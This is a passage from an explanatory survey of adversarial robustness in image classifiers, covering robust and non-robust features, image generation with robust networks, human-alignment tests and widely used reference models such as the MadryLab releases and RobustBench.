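| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, starting from images | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, starting from noise | Standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Rebuilt from standard network, starting from images | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

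Standard training on the rebuilt images gives considerable robustness without any attacks during training. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps, or with the Carlini-Wagner loss, lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so a weak test does not explain the result. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images probably do not just encode the first network's weights.

Training on the rebuilt set still falls 34 points short of adversarial training at a limit of 0.25. Building the set also requires an adversarially trained network, so the method doesn't remove the need for adversarial training.

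### Training on images whose labels look wrong

The second experiment does the reverse and tries to leave only non-robust features connected to the label. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. The L2 limit on the changes was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet, so to a person the images looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong.

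They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, every image got a random target. In the other, every image got the class after its own in the list, so that every dog might have the label "frog". They trained new networks on these sets in the standard way and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
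| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% in the last row is the most surprising result, because a network that had learned from the visible content would label every dog in the test set a frog and get almost nothing right. The network must have learned patterns that the attack added, which people can't see but which also occur in real photographs of the target class.

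Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the next-class images they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most vulnerable to transfer attacks from the ResNet-50. This pattern is expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features.

### Objections to the robust-features account

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the attack may also shift the robust features slightly towards the target class. With random targets, a network could learn something from this shift alone. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some of the accuracy could come from this leakage, but describe the amount as small. The next-class version answers the objection better, because its robust features still mainly indicate the original class, so learning from them would lower test accuracy.

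Nakkiran (2019) raises a more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing adversarial examples that exploit faults in one classifier rather than useful features in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiments show that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, without ruling out others. As long as useful non-robust features exist, a network will remain vulnerable unless its training discourages their use. The reply is sound, but it makes the claim narrower than the paper's title. The experiments do not measure what share of adversarial examples comes from such features.

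Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A feature can count as useful and non-robust if it is the sum of a robust part that predicts the class and a fragile part that does not, even though an attacker can change only the fragile part. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but note that networks trained on such features could not have done well on the ordinary test images.

### Gradients that follow the outlines of objects

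Tsipras and colleagues visualized the image gradients of different networks. Standard networks' gradients look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks tend to have their largest values along edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values, so the pattern does not come from later processing.

Ilyas and colleagues give a possible reason, using two classes that scatter around the centres μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread in each direction. The best ordinary classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which favour directions with little spread, even if the centres are close together in those directions. For a slightly simplified version of the problem and small enough limits, Ilyas and colleagues proved that L2 adversarial training replaces Σ with

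Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is large when ε is small.

Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the two variances are 1 and 0.0004. The second feature is very reliable because its centres are five standard deviations from zero, but a change of only 0.2 moves it from one centre to the other. The ordinary weights are (1, 250), which make an angle of 84 degrees with the line between the centres. With λ = 4, the robust weights are about (0.69, 0.38), and the angle falls to 24 degrees.

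The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, so the robust classifier's gradient points much more directly from one class to the other. Photographs do not follow this model, but it suggests why a robust network's gradient might show class differences that people can see.

Following the gradient further makes the effect stronger. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with limits far above those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, for example, they trained at an L2 limit of 1 and attacked at 40. The images made with robust networks often looked like members of another class, while those made with standard networks looked like noisy versions of the originals. The attacked CIFAR-10 horse in an earlier section, which looked like a dog, shows the same effect of robust training. Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory, and they judged the images by eye.

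### Recovering images from internal representations

The representation is a much shorter list of numbers than the image, so many images can share nearly the same one. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested whether such images also look alike. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and looked for the change δ that minimises

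‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂,

where R is the network's representation. With a standard ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With an L2-trained ResNet-50, it looked like the target. This also worked when the search started from noise, and when the target was a random pattern or an object from a class that the network had never seen.

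Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. In the standard network, a small δ was enough to bring the image's representation close to the target's, but in the robust network δ had to be much larger than the limit used in training. Training against small changes had therefore affected how the network represents images far beyond that limit.

The same method can show what a single entry of the representation responds to. Engstrom and colleagues maximised R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ, the value of entry i, starting from noise or from a photograph. In robust networks, maximising a given entry tended to produce the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from every starting point. Test images with high values for that entry also contained the pattern. By stopping as soon as the chosen entry exceeded all the others, the researchers could add stripes to a photograph while keeping the rest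 of its content.

In standard networks, the pictures produced by plain gradient steps were mostly meaningless to people. Earlier researchers got better pictures by adding constraints, such as smoothness, but this made it hard to tell which parts of a picture came from the network and which from the constraint. Robust networks avoid this problem because plain gradient steps are enough to produce meaningful pictures.

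### Generating images with a classifier alone

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to create new images. To generate an image of class y, they proceed as follows:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the training images of class y, and draw a random sample x₀ from it. The sample is a blurry patch of colours typical of the class.
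2. Run targeted PGD from x₀ to minimise the loss for y, keeping the total L2 change within a large limit.

The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 limit of 3 and took 60 steps of size 1, with the total change limited to 40. A change of 40 spread evenly over the image moves every pixel value by about 0.1. The network had only 45% clean accuracy, yet it produced recognisable images of many classes.

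Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. Their ImageNet images scored 259, higher than the 233 scored by BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On CIFAR-10, their images scored 7.5, lower than BigGAN's 9.2.

The ImageNet score is misleading because, as Santurkar and colleagues explain, their images are adversarial examples, which can transfer to the classifier that computes the score and make it overconfident. By Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, their images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. It's striking that a classifier could generate such images at all, but the robust classifier was therefore a much worse generator than BigGAN.

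Robust classifiers can perform other image tasks with small changes to the objective. To fill in a missing part of a picture, Santurkar and colleagues minimise the loss for the correct class and add a penalty for changing the undamaged part. To sharpen a small picture, they enlarge it, then change it within a small L2 limit to raise the score of its class. On Restricted ImageNet, this sharpening gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, barely above the 21.30 from bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images. The results looked sharper mainly in the parts that matter for the class.

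Later work combined robust classifiers with stronger generators such as diffusion models, which can use a classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one and reports better images, which it attributes to more informative gradients.

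### L2 and L-infinity networks compared

Most of these results come from networks trained under L2. Santurkar and colleagues report one failure under L-infinity. They trained classifiers to separate horses from zebras, then used PGD to turn images of each animal into the other. With the L2 network, PGD added or removed stripes. The L-infinity network seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so turning zebras into horses did not work as intended.

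This is a single small dataset, and Santurkar and colleagues blame the easy task, which a network can solve from the background without learning much about the animals. Tsipras and colleagues found images resembling other classes with both L2 and L-infinity training, so the effect does not require L2 training. Neither study compares the norms closely enough to show which gives better images.

### Comparisons with human and monkey vision

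Showing the images to people who don't know how they were made is a better test than relying on the researchers' own impression. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes several lines of evidence that robust networks have something in common with biological vision.

One way to compare robust classifiers with human vision is to use model metamers, which are images that differ from a natural image but produce nearly the same activity inside a network. They can be made by matching representations, as Engstrom and colleagues did. If people recognise the object in a metamer, they and the network can both ignore its differences from the original. Reznik and colleagues cite 2023 work by Feather and colleagues as evidence that robust networks and people ignore some of the same differences. But Feather and colleagues also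 found that people's recognition of a network's metamers closely tracked recognition by other networks. Metamers that other networks failed to recognise were also hard for people, which suggests that each network ignores some differences that affect recognition by people and other networks.

Researchers have also changed images to alter a robust network's answer, then asked people which category they saw. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that these changes also shifted human judgements. In studies from 2022 and 2025, images optimised on robust networks changed responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. In 2026, Prince and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural responses than non-robust ones.

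These effects require only partial agreement between human and network classifications. Adding stripes to a horse may make both a person and a network more likely to classify it as a zebra, but they may differ in how many stripes it takes. Reznik and colleagues therefore looked for images that robust networks classify differently, and asked people to choose between the networks' classifications.

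An earlier study by Golan and colleagues, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, changed pixels directly to create images that two networks labelled differently. When one network was robust and the other was not, people tended to agree with the robust network's label. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the image.

### A test on images that divide robust networks

To get images with recognisable objects, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN instead of changing pixels. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained at L-infinity 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B (a vision transformer), ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, A and B, and looked for an image x that minimises

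−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. The sum is low only when the first network confidently answers A and the second confidently answers B. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator. It used an evolutionary method that tries 22 candidates at a time and needs no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of A and B. The final set had three images for each of these pairs with each of the six pairs of networks, or 1,008 images in total. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between A and B and stating their confidence.

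On the images made with it, each network matched individual people's choices about half the time: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority choice of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images do not explain the difference, because even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

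The two convolutional networks showed slight agreement (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L) on a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to confident answers. The two transformers' scores were not clearly above zero.

### Why this is a severe test

The average agreement of about 50% follows from the design. The two networks in each pair give opposite answers on every image, so each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. Each pair's agreement rates therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four networks must be 50%.

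No network matched people's choices much better than the others did. If one of them had placed its class boundaries where people do, it would have matched their choices about 86% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's probabilities. That network matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

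The result does not measure how often robust networks disagree with people on ordinary photographs. Suppose two networks each match people on 95% of photographs and make their mistakes on different ones. They disagree with each other on 10% of the photographs, and each matches people on half of those. A test that used only the disputed photographs would therefore score both networks at 50%.

Like an adversarial attack, the test searches for the cases where a network is most likely to fail, so passing would have been strong evidence of human-like categories. Failure shows that large disagreements between networks and humans exist, but not how common they are.

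Networks matched people more often on images they had not been used to make. Each of the four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other three. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other networks from RobustBench, which matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. Part of the failure is therefore specific to the network under attack, but the 17 networks still fell 14 points short of the agreement between two people, even though the images did not target them. This gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images came from a search for disagreement between similar networks.

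Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more closely with people. A comparison of so few networks could easily miss a moderate relationship, but this one gives no reason to expect that networks ranked higher on the leaderboard have more human-like categories.

These results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within small balls around natural images, and the generated images may lie outside them. The test covers only L-infinity networks, whereas most of the recovered and generated images described above came from L2 networks. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether training under another norm would bring a network's categories closer to people's.

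## Why certain released models became reference points

Reznik and colleagues downloaded all the networks in their study, which saved days of computation per network and let other researchers repeat the test on the same weights. Researchers studying attacks, features and transfer learning keep using the same few released networks, even though later ones are far more robust.

### The 2017 challenge networks

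In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues published the training code and architecture of their MNIST network, kept its weights and random seed secret, and invited anyone to attack it. A CIFAR-10 version followed in July. Each entrant submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the organisers ran the secret network on them. Entrants could train their own copies of the network with the public code but had no access to the secret network's gradients. The organisers also published a cryptographic hash of each weight file in advance, so anyone could check that they had not swapped the network.

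The networks became more useful once the contest was over. Mądry and colleagues released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. The network, the images and the limit were now the same for everyone, so a lower accuracy could only mean a stronger attack. These are some of the results for the CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
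|---|---|---|
| FGSM | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| MultiTargeted | 2019 | 44.03% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

Three years of new attacks lowered the accuracy by only 3.0 points from the first PGD result, and restarting PGD accounts for 1.8 of those points. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts in November 2017 and 88.00% under the best attack on the leaderboard in August 2021, a difference of 162 images. The MNIST network's record covers only L-infinity attacks because its apparent L2 robustness came from masked gradients.

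Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Each restart of PGD targets a different wrong class t and raises z_t − z_y, the score of that class minus the score of the correct one. They explain the benefit with an "image" that has a single value and three possible classes. Raising the value brings the second class's score closer to the correct one's but never past it, while lowering the value can make the third class score highest. Ordinary PGD with the margin loss moves in whichever direction increases the loss from its random start. If half the starts lead the wrong way, two runs succeed 75% of the time, whereas targeting each wrong class once always succeeds.

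The same weakness appeared when Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error was possible, ordinary PGD with two runs found one 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. They proved that targeting each wrong class always finds the best attack on a linear classifier. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but adversarially trained networks stay fairly close to linear within the range of allowed perturbations, which may be why this approach works well on them.

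MultiTargeted also reduced the accuracy of the released TRADES network to 53.07%, and AutoAttack later gave 53.08%. On both networks, the results of the two attacks differ by at most one test image. The attacks are not fully independent, because AutoAttack also targets every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but the agreement suggests that similar attacks would lower the accuracy only slightly further.

Croce and Hein had already used the networks by Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES networks to develop APGD, which is part of AutoAttack. They ran PGD with momentum on these networks for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and compared it with APGD at budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. APGD reached a higher loss in every case.

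### The *robustness* library

Four students in Mądry's group wrote MadryLab's *robustness package*, released in 2019, and used it in almost all of their projects. Its one routine for changing images runs PGD with a given norm, limit, step size, number of steps and loss. With a different loss, the same routine can recover or generate images instead of attacking them, as in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues and Santurkar and colleagues in the previous section. The group also used the package for BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that test how well classifiers perform when the subtypes within a class change.

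The ResNet-50s released with the library let other researchers repeat such work without training anything. Croce and colleagues give AutoAttack results for three of them, shown here next to MadryLab's own figures for 100-step PGD:

| Dataset and limit | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 90.83% | 70.11% | 69.24% |
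| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.56% | 33.38% | 29.22% |

PGD had overstated robustness only modestly, by about 4 points for the L-infinity results and less than 1 point for the L2 result. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity network was valuable because it belonged to a matched set. It did not hold the record even in 2019, since TRADES had already reached 53.08%.

### The robust ImageNet collection

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues extended this idea to more architectures in their 2020 paper *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* For their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide, each at a range of L2 limits. They released these networks along with L-infinity versions.

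Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) made the collection available on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. One upload contains 69 files, with names that give the architecture, norm and perturbation limit (ε). Examples include a ResNet-50 of four times the standard width at L2 0.01 and one of twice the standard width at L-infinity "4.0", which means 4/255. Models trained with a limit of 0.01 have almost no protection against the usual attacks, but they let researchers see how a network's behaviour changes as ε rises from nearly zero.

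RobustBench lists three of the L-infinity networks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ResNet-18 has 25.32% accuracy, ResNet-50 has 34.96% and the twice-wide ResNet-50 has 38.14%.

### Transfer learning with robust networks

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one large dataset for another task with fewer images. Earlier work had found that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better. Robust networks have lower ImageNet accuracy, so they might transfer worse, but their representations appear to capture more of what people see in an image, which might help.

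Salman and colleagues tested this on twelve datasets in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the ImageNet network's weights and trained a new linear classifier on the outputs of its second-to-last layer. In full-network transfer, they started from those weights and updated all of them by training on the new task. Each figure below is the best accuracy they found across architectures and training settings, and for robust networks also across values of ε, averaged over three runs.

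| Dataset | Fixed, standard | Fixed, robust | Full, standard | Full, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.69% | 44.14% | 86.57% | 86.24% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.35% | 50.72% | 75.71% | 76.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31% | 95.53% | 97.63% | 98.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14% | 81.08% | 85.99% | 89.04% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.12% | 92.76% | 94.75% | 95.62% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.78% | 85.08% | 86.55% | 87.62% |
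| Cars | 44.63% | 50.67% | 91.52% | 91.48% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.09% | 70.37% | 75.80% | 76.93% |
| Flowers | 91.90% | 91.84% | 97.04% | 97.21% |
| Food | 65.79% | 69.26% | 88.64% | 89.12% |
| Pets | 91.83% | 92.05% | 94.20% | 94.53% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.92% | 58.75% | 63.72% | 64.89% |

With fixed features, the robust networks did better on eleven of the twelve datasets, and their average gain over all twelve was 5.1 points. Most of that gain comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the average over the other ten is 2.6 points. With full-network transfer, they did better on ten datasets, but the average gain was 0.8 points.

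The comparison somewhat favours the robust networks, because Salman and colleagues could choose the best of several values of ε, while a standard network has no such setting. Picking the best of many similar networks raises the result even if none is truly better. This could explain several of the gains of less than one point, but not the gains of 14 and 21 points on the CIFAR datasets.

The same caution applies to the tests on locating and outlining objects, which are scored by average precision out of 100. On the smaller of two object-detection datasets, the best of twelve robust networks scored 53.87, and the single standard network scored 52.80. On the larger, COCO, the best of three robust networks scored 40.07, and the standard one scored 39.80.

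The best ε was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for most of the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best value depends on how fine the details separating the classes are. If two classes differ only by a small change to a single pixel, a network trained to ignore changes of that size cannot tell them apart.

CIFAR images avoid this problem because they are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side before they enter the network. If enlarging repeats each pixel, one pixel becomes a block of 49, and the L2 size of any difference grows by a factor of √49 = 7. A difference of 0.5 in one pixel value becomes 3.5, which is larger than the changes a network trained at 3.0 learns to ignore. In a photograph that is already full size, the same difference stays at 0.5.

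To test whether image resolution explains why the effect of ε on accuracy differs between datasets, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The effect then looked almost the same on every dataset as on CIFAR. This is good evidence that resolution matters, but they consider the explanation unproven because image size is only a rough measure of how fine the relevant details are.

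They also propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that increasing one usually reduces the other. To separate the two effects, they trained six architectures at ε = 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12%, and accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose with it, from 95.99% to 98.67%. A linear fit explained 97% of the variation, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. For a given ε, a more accurate robust network is therefore likely to transfer better. Robust networks also kept improving as they became wider, whereas standard ones levelled off or got worse.

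It is still unclear why robustness helps at all. One proposal is that robust features are closer to those that people use. Reznik and colleagues found little support for this, but they tested the final answers of L-infinity networks, not the features of L2 networks. Another is that robust networks rely less on texture. Salman and colleagues compared them with networks trained on images with randomised textures, and the adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset tested, so relying less on texture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

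### RobustBench's model collection

RobustBench brought networks from many papers into one place. A user needs only an identifier, made from the first author's surname, the year and a word from the title. This line of code downloads the network by Carmon and colleagues and prepares it for use:

`load_model(model_name='Carmon2019Unlabeled', dataset='cifar10', threat_model='Linf')`

In their introductory example, Croce and colleagues attack this network on 50 test images. It classifies 46 correctly before the attack, 29 after ordinary PGD and 26 after the two APGD attacks, which take less than half a minute in total. Accuracy after the APGD attacks is therefore 52%, with a standard error of about 7 points because there are so few images. The official figure of 59.53% comes from the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images.

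RobustBench runs the same test on every network, so its figures are comparable, which figures from separate papers often are not. For the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks that Reznik and colleagues used, the developers reported 62.3% and 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while RobustBench measured 59.56% and 58.48% on 5,000.

MeanSparse appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench now lists the modified model's best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, after an adapted attack using APGD and BPDA, the method that gets around masked gradients. The apparent gain was therefore an artefact of testing, and the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 holds the record.

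The other MeanSparse results also fell. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, Croce and colleagues list 84.33%, down from 87.28% in Bunzel's survey. That leaves the network by Wang and colleagues in first place with 84.97%. On ImageNet, Swin-L scores 58.92% with MeanSparse and 59.56% without it.

### What researchers choose, and why

Researchers seldom explain in detail why they picked a network, but their choices show that they don't require high robustness. In late 2020, the *robustness* library's L-infinity network ranked 25th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and the 2017 challenge network ranked 29th. By spring 2026 they had dropped to 75th and 79th.

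A model needs open weights to become a reference point, but open weights cannot explain why only a few models did. Of the 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard, 75 can be loaded with one line of code.

A model is more useful as a reference point if it has withstood many attacks, especially for papers that propose new ones. When years of attacks have barely lowered a model's accuracy, even a small further drop is informative. A model whose measured accuracy might still collapse is a poor standard. One RobustBench entry adds a module based on differential equations to an existing WideResNet-70-16, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial images computed on the original network lowered the new one's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%. The original network therefore provided both the images that exposed the overestimate and the accuracy to compare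 against.

The networks from the *robustness* library and from Salman and colleagues have a different advantage in that they come in sets whose members differ in little besides ε. Researchers need such sets to study how ε affects transfer learning or the look of an image's gradient, and a leaderboard's top entries don't provide them. The releases also include L2 networks for ImageNet, a category RobustBench's collection lacks. Most of the work on features and image generation used L2 networks.

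The 2017 networks benefited from being early, since they had few rivals when researchers writing attack papers began to need a common target. But this advantage seems to fade. The challenge network for CIFAR-10 is not in the one-line collection, and when Shirian and colleagues needed adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2026, they used newer ones.

Ease of loading probably explains many recent choices of model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports its results under RobustBench's identifiers. For the network `Andriushchenko2020Understanding`, PGD with a single loss left at least 46.62% accuracy, and switching between three losses during the attack left 44.50%. RobustBench lists 43.93% under AutoAttack, so a reader can see that switching losses closed most of the gap between single-loss PGD and AutoAttack, with less computation than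 AutoAttack needs.

Even undefended networks can become reference points through RobustBench. Shirian and colleagues took their undefended WideResNet-28-10 models from there. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 9,478 of the 10,000 test images correctly, which matches the 94.78% accuracy RobustBench lists and confirms that they had loaded the right weights.

Reznik and colleagues chose networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. They wanted both a convolutional network and a transformer with high robust accuracy, so they took ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For their wider comparison, they started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks. The *robustness* library's ResNet-50 would have been a poor choice for a study of the most robust classifiers available.

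### The drawbacks of familiar networks

The most obvious problem with these reference models is their old training recipes. RobustBench has three ResNet-50s trained for L-infinity robustness on ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 26.24%, 29.22% and 34.96% at 4/255. A finding about "the robust ResNet-50" may therefore depend on which one the researcher downloaded. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller pre-activation ResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images reaches 58.50%, 9 points higher than the library's ResNet-50.

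Researchers may also copy old settings along with the code. A sample training run in the library's documentation uses an L2 limit of 0.5 and 20 attack steps of length 1.5. The ball of allowed changes is 1.0 across, so every step lands outside it and the attack can never refine a change within it. A shorter step would be better for training a new network.

Most releases provide one trained network per setting. If networks trained at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.0 differ by half a point on some measure, a second run with another random seed might reverse the order, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of ε. Testing on more images does not help, because the uncertainty comes from training.

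The architectures are also similar. Only three of the 75 downloadable CIFAR-10 networks are transformers, and the rest are residual networks or build on them. The entries are not independent either. Reznik and colleagues had to drop seven of their 24 ImageNet networks: the two they had already used, two smaller versions of those, and three that other researchers had built from the same weights. Counting such related networks separately would make a finding look more general than it is.

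Researchers can also tune an attack to a familiar network. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD, with its optimiser, step size and loss adjusted to the MNIST challenge network, reduced accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.36% for their own MultiTargeted attack. The difference is only 15 images, and it reflects the tuning more than any general advantage of PGD. They recommend tuning PGD separately for each network. Developers should therefore also test a new attack on networks they did not use while designing it.

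A result for one robust network may not hold for another. In the L1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, a cap of 32/255 on the change to each pixel value preserved 95% of APGD's success on a network trained against L1 attacks, and a cap of 64/255 did so on one trained with MSD. No cap did so on the L-infinity transformers.

Croce and colleagues give a simpler example, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest artificial fog. A standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 38.8% for the library's ResNet-50, 31.1% for the network by Carmon and colleagues and 22.0% for one by Rice and colleagues. The three robust networks thus scored 36 to 52 percentage points lower than the standard one. Their order also differs from their ranking under AutoAttack, where the network by Carmon and colleagues is the most robust of the three.
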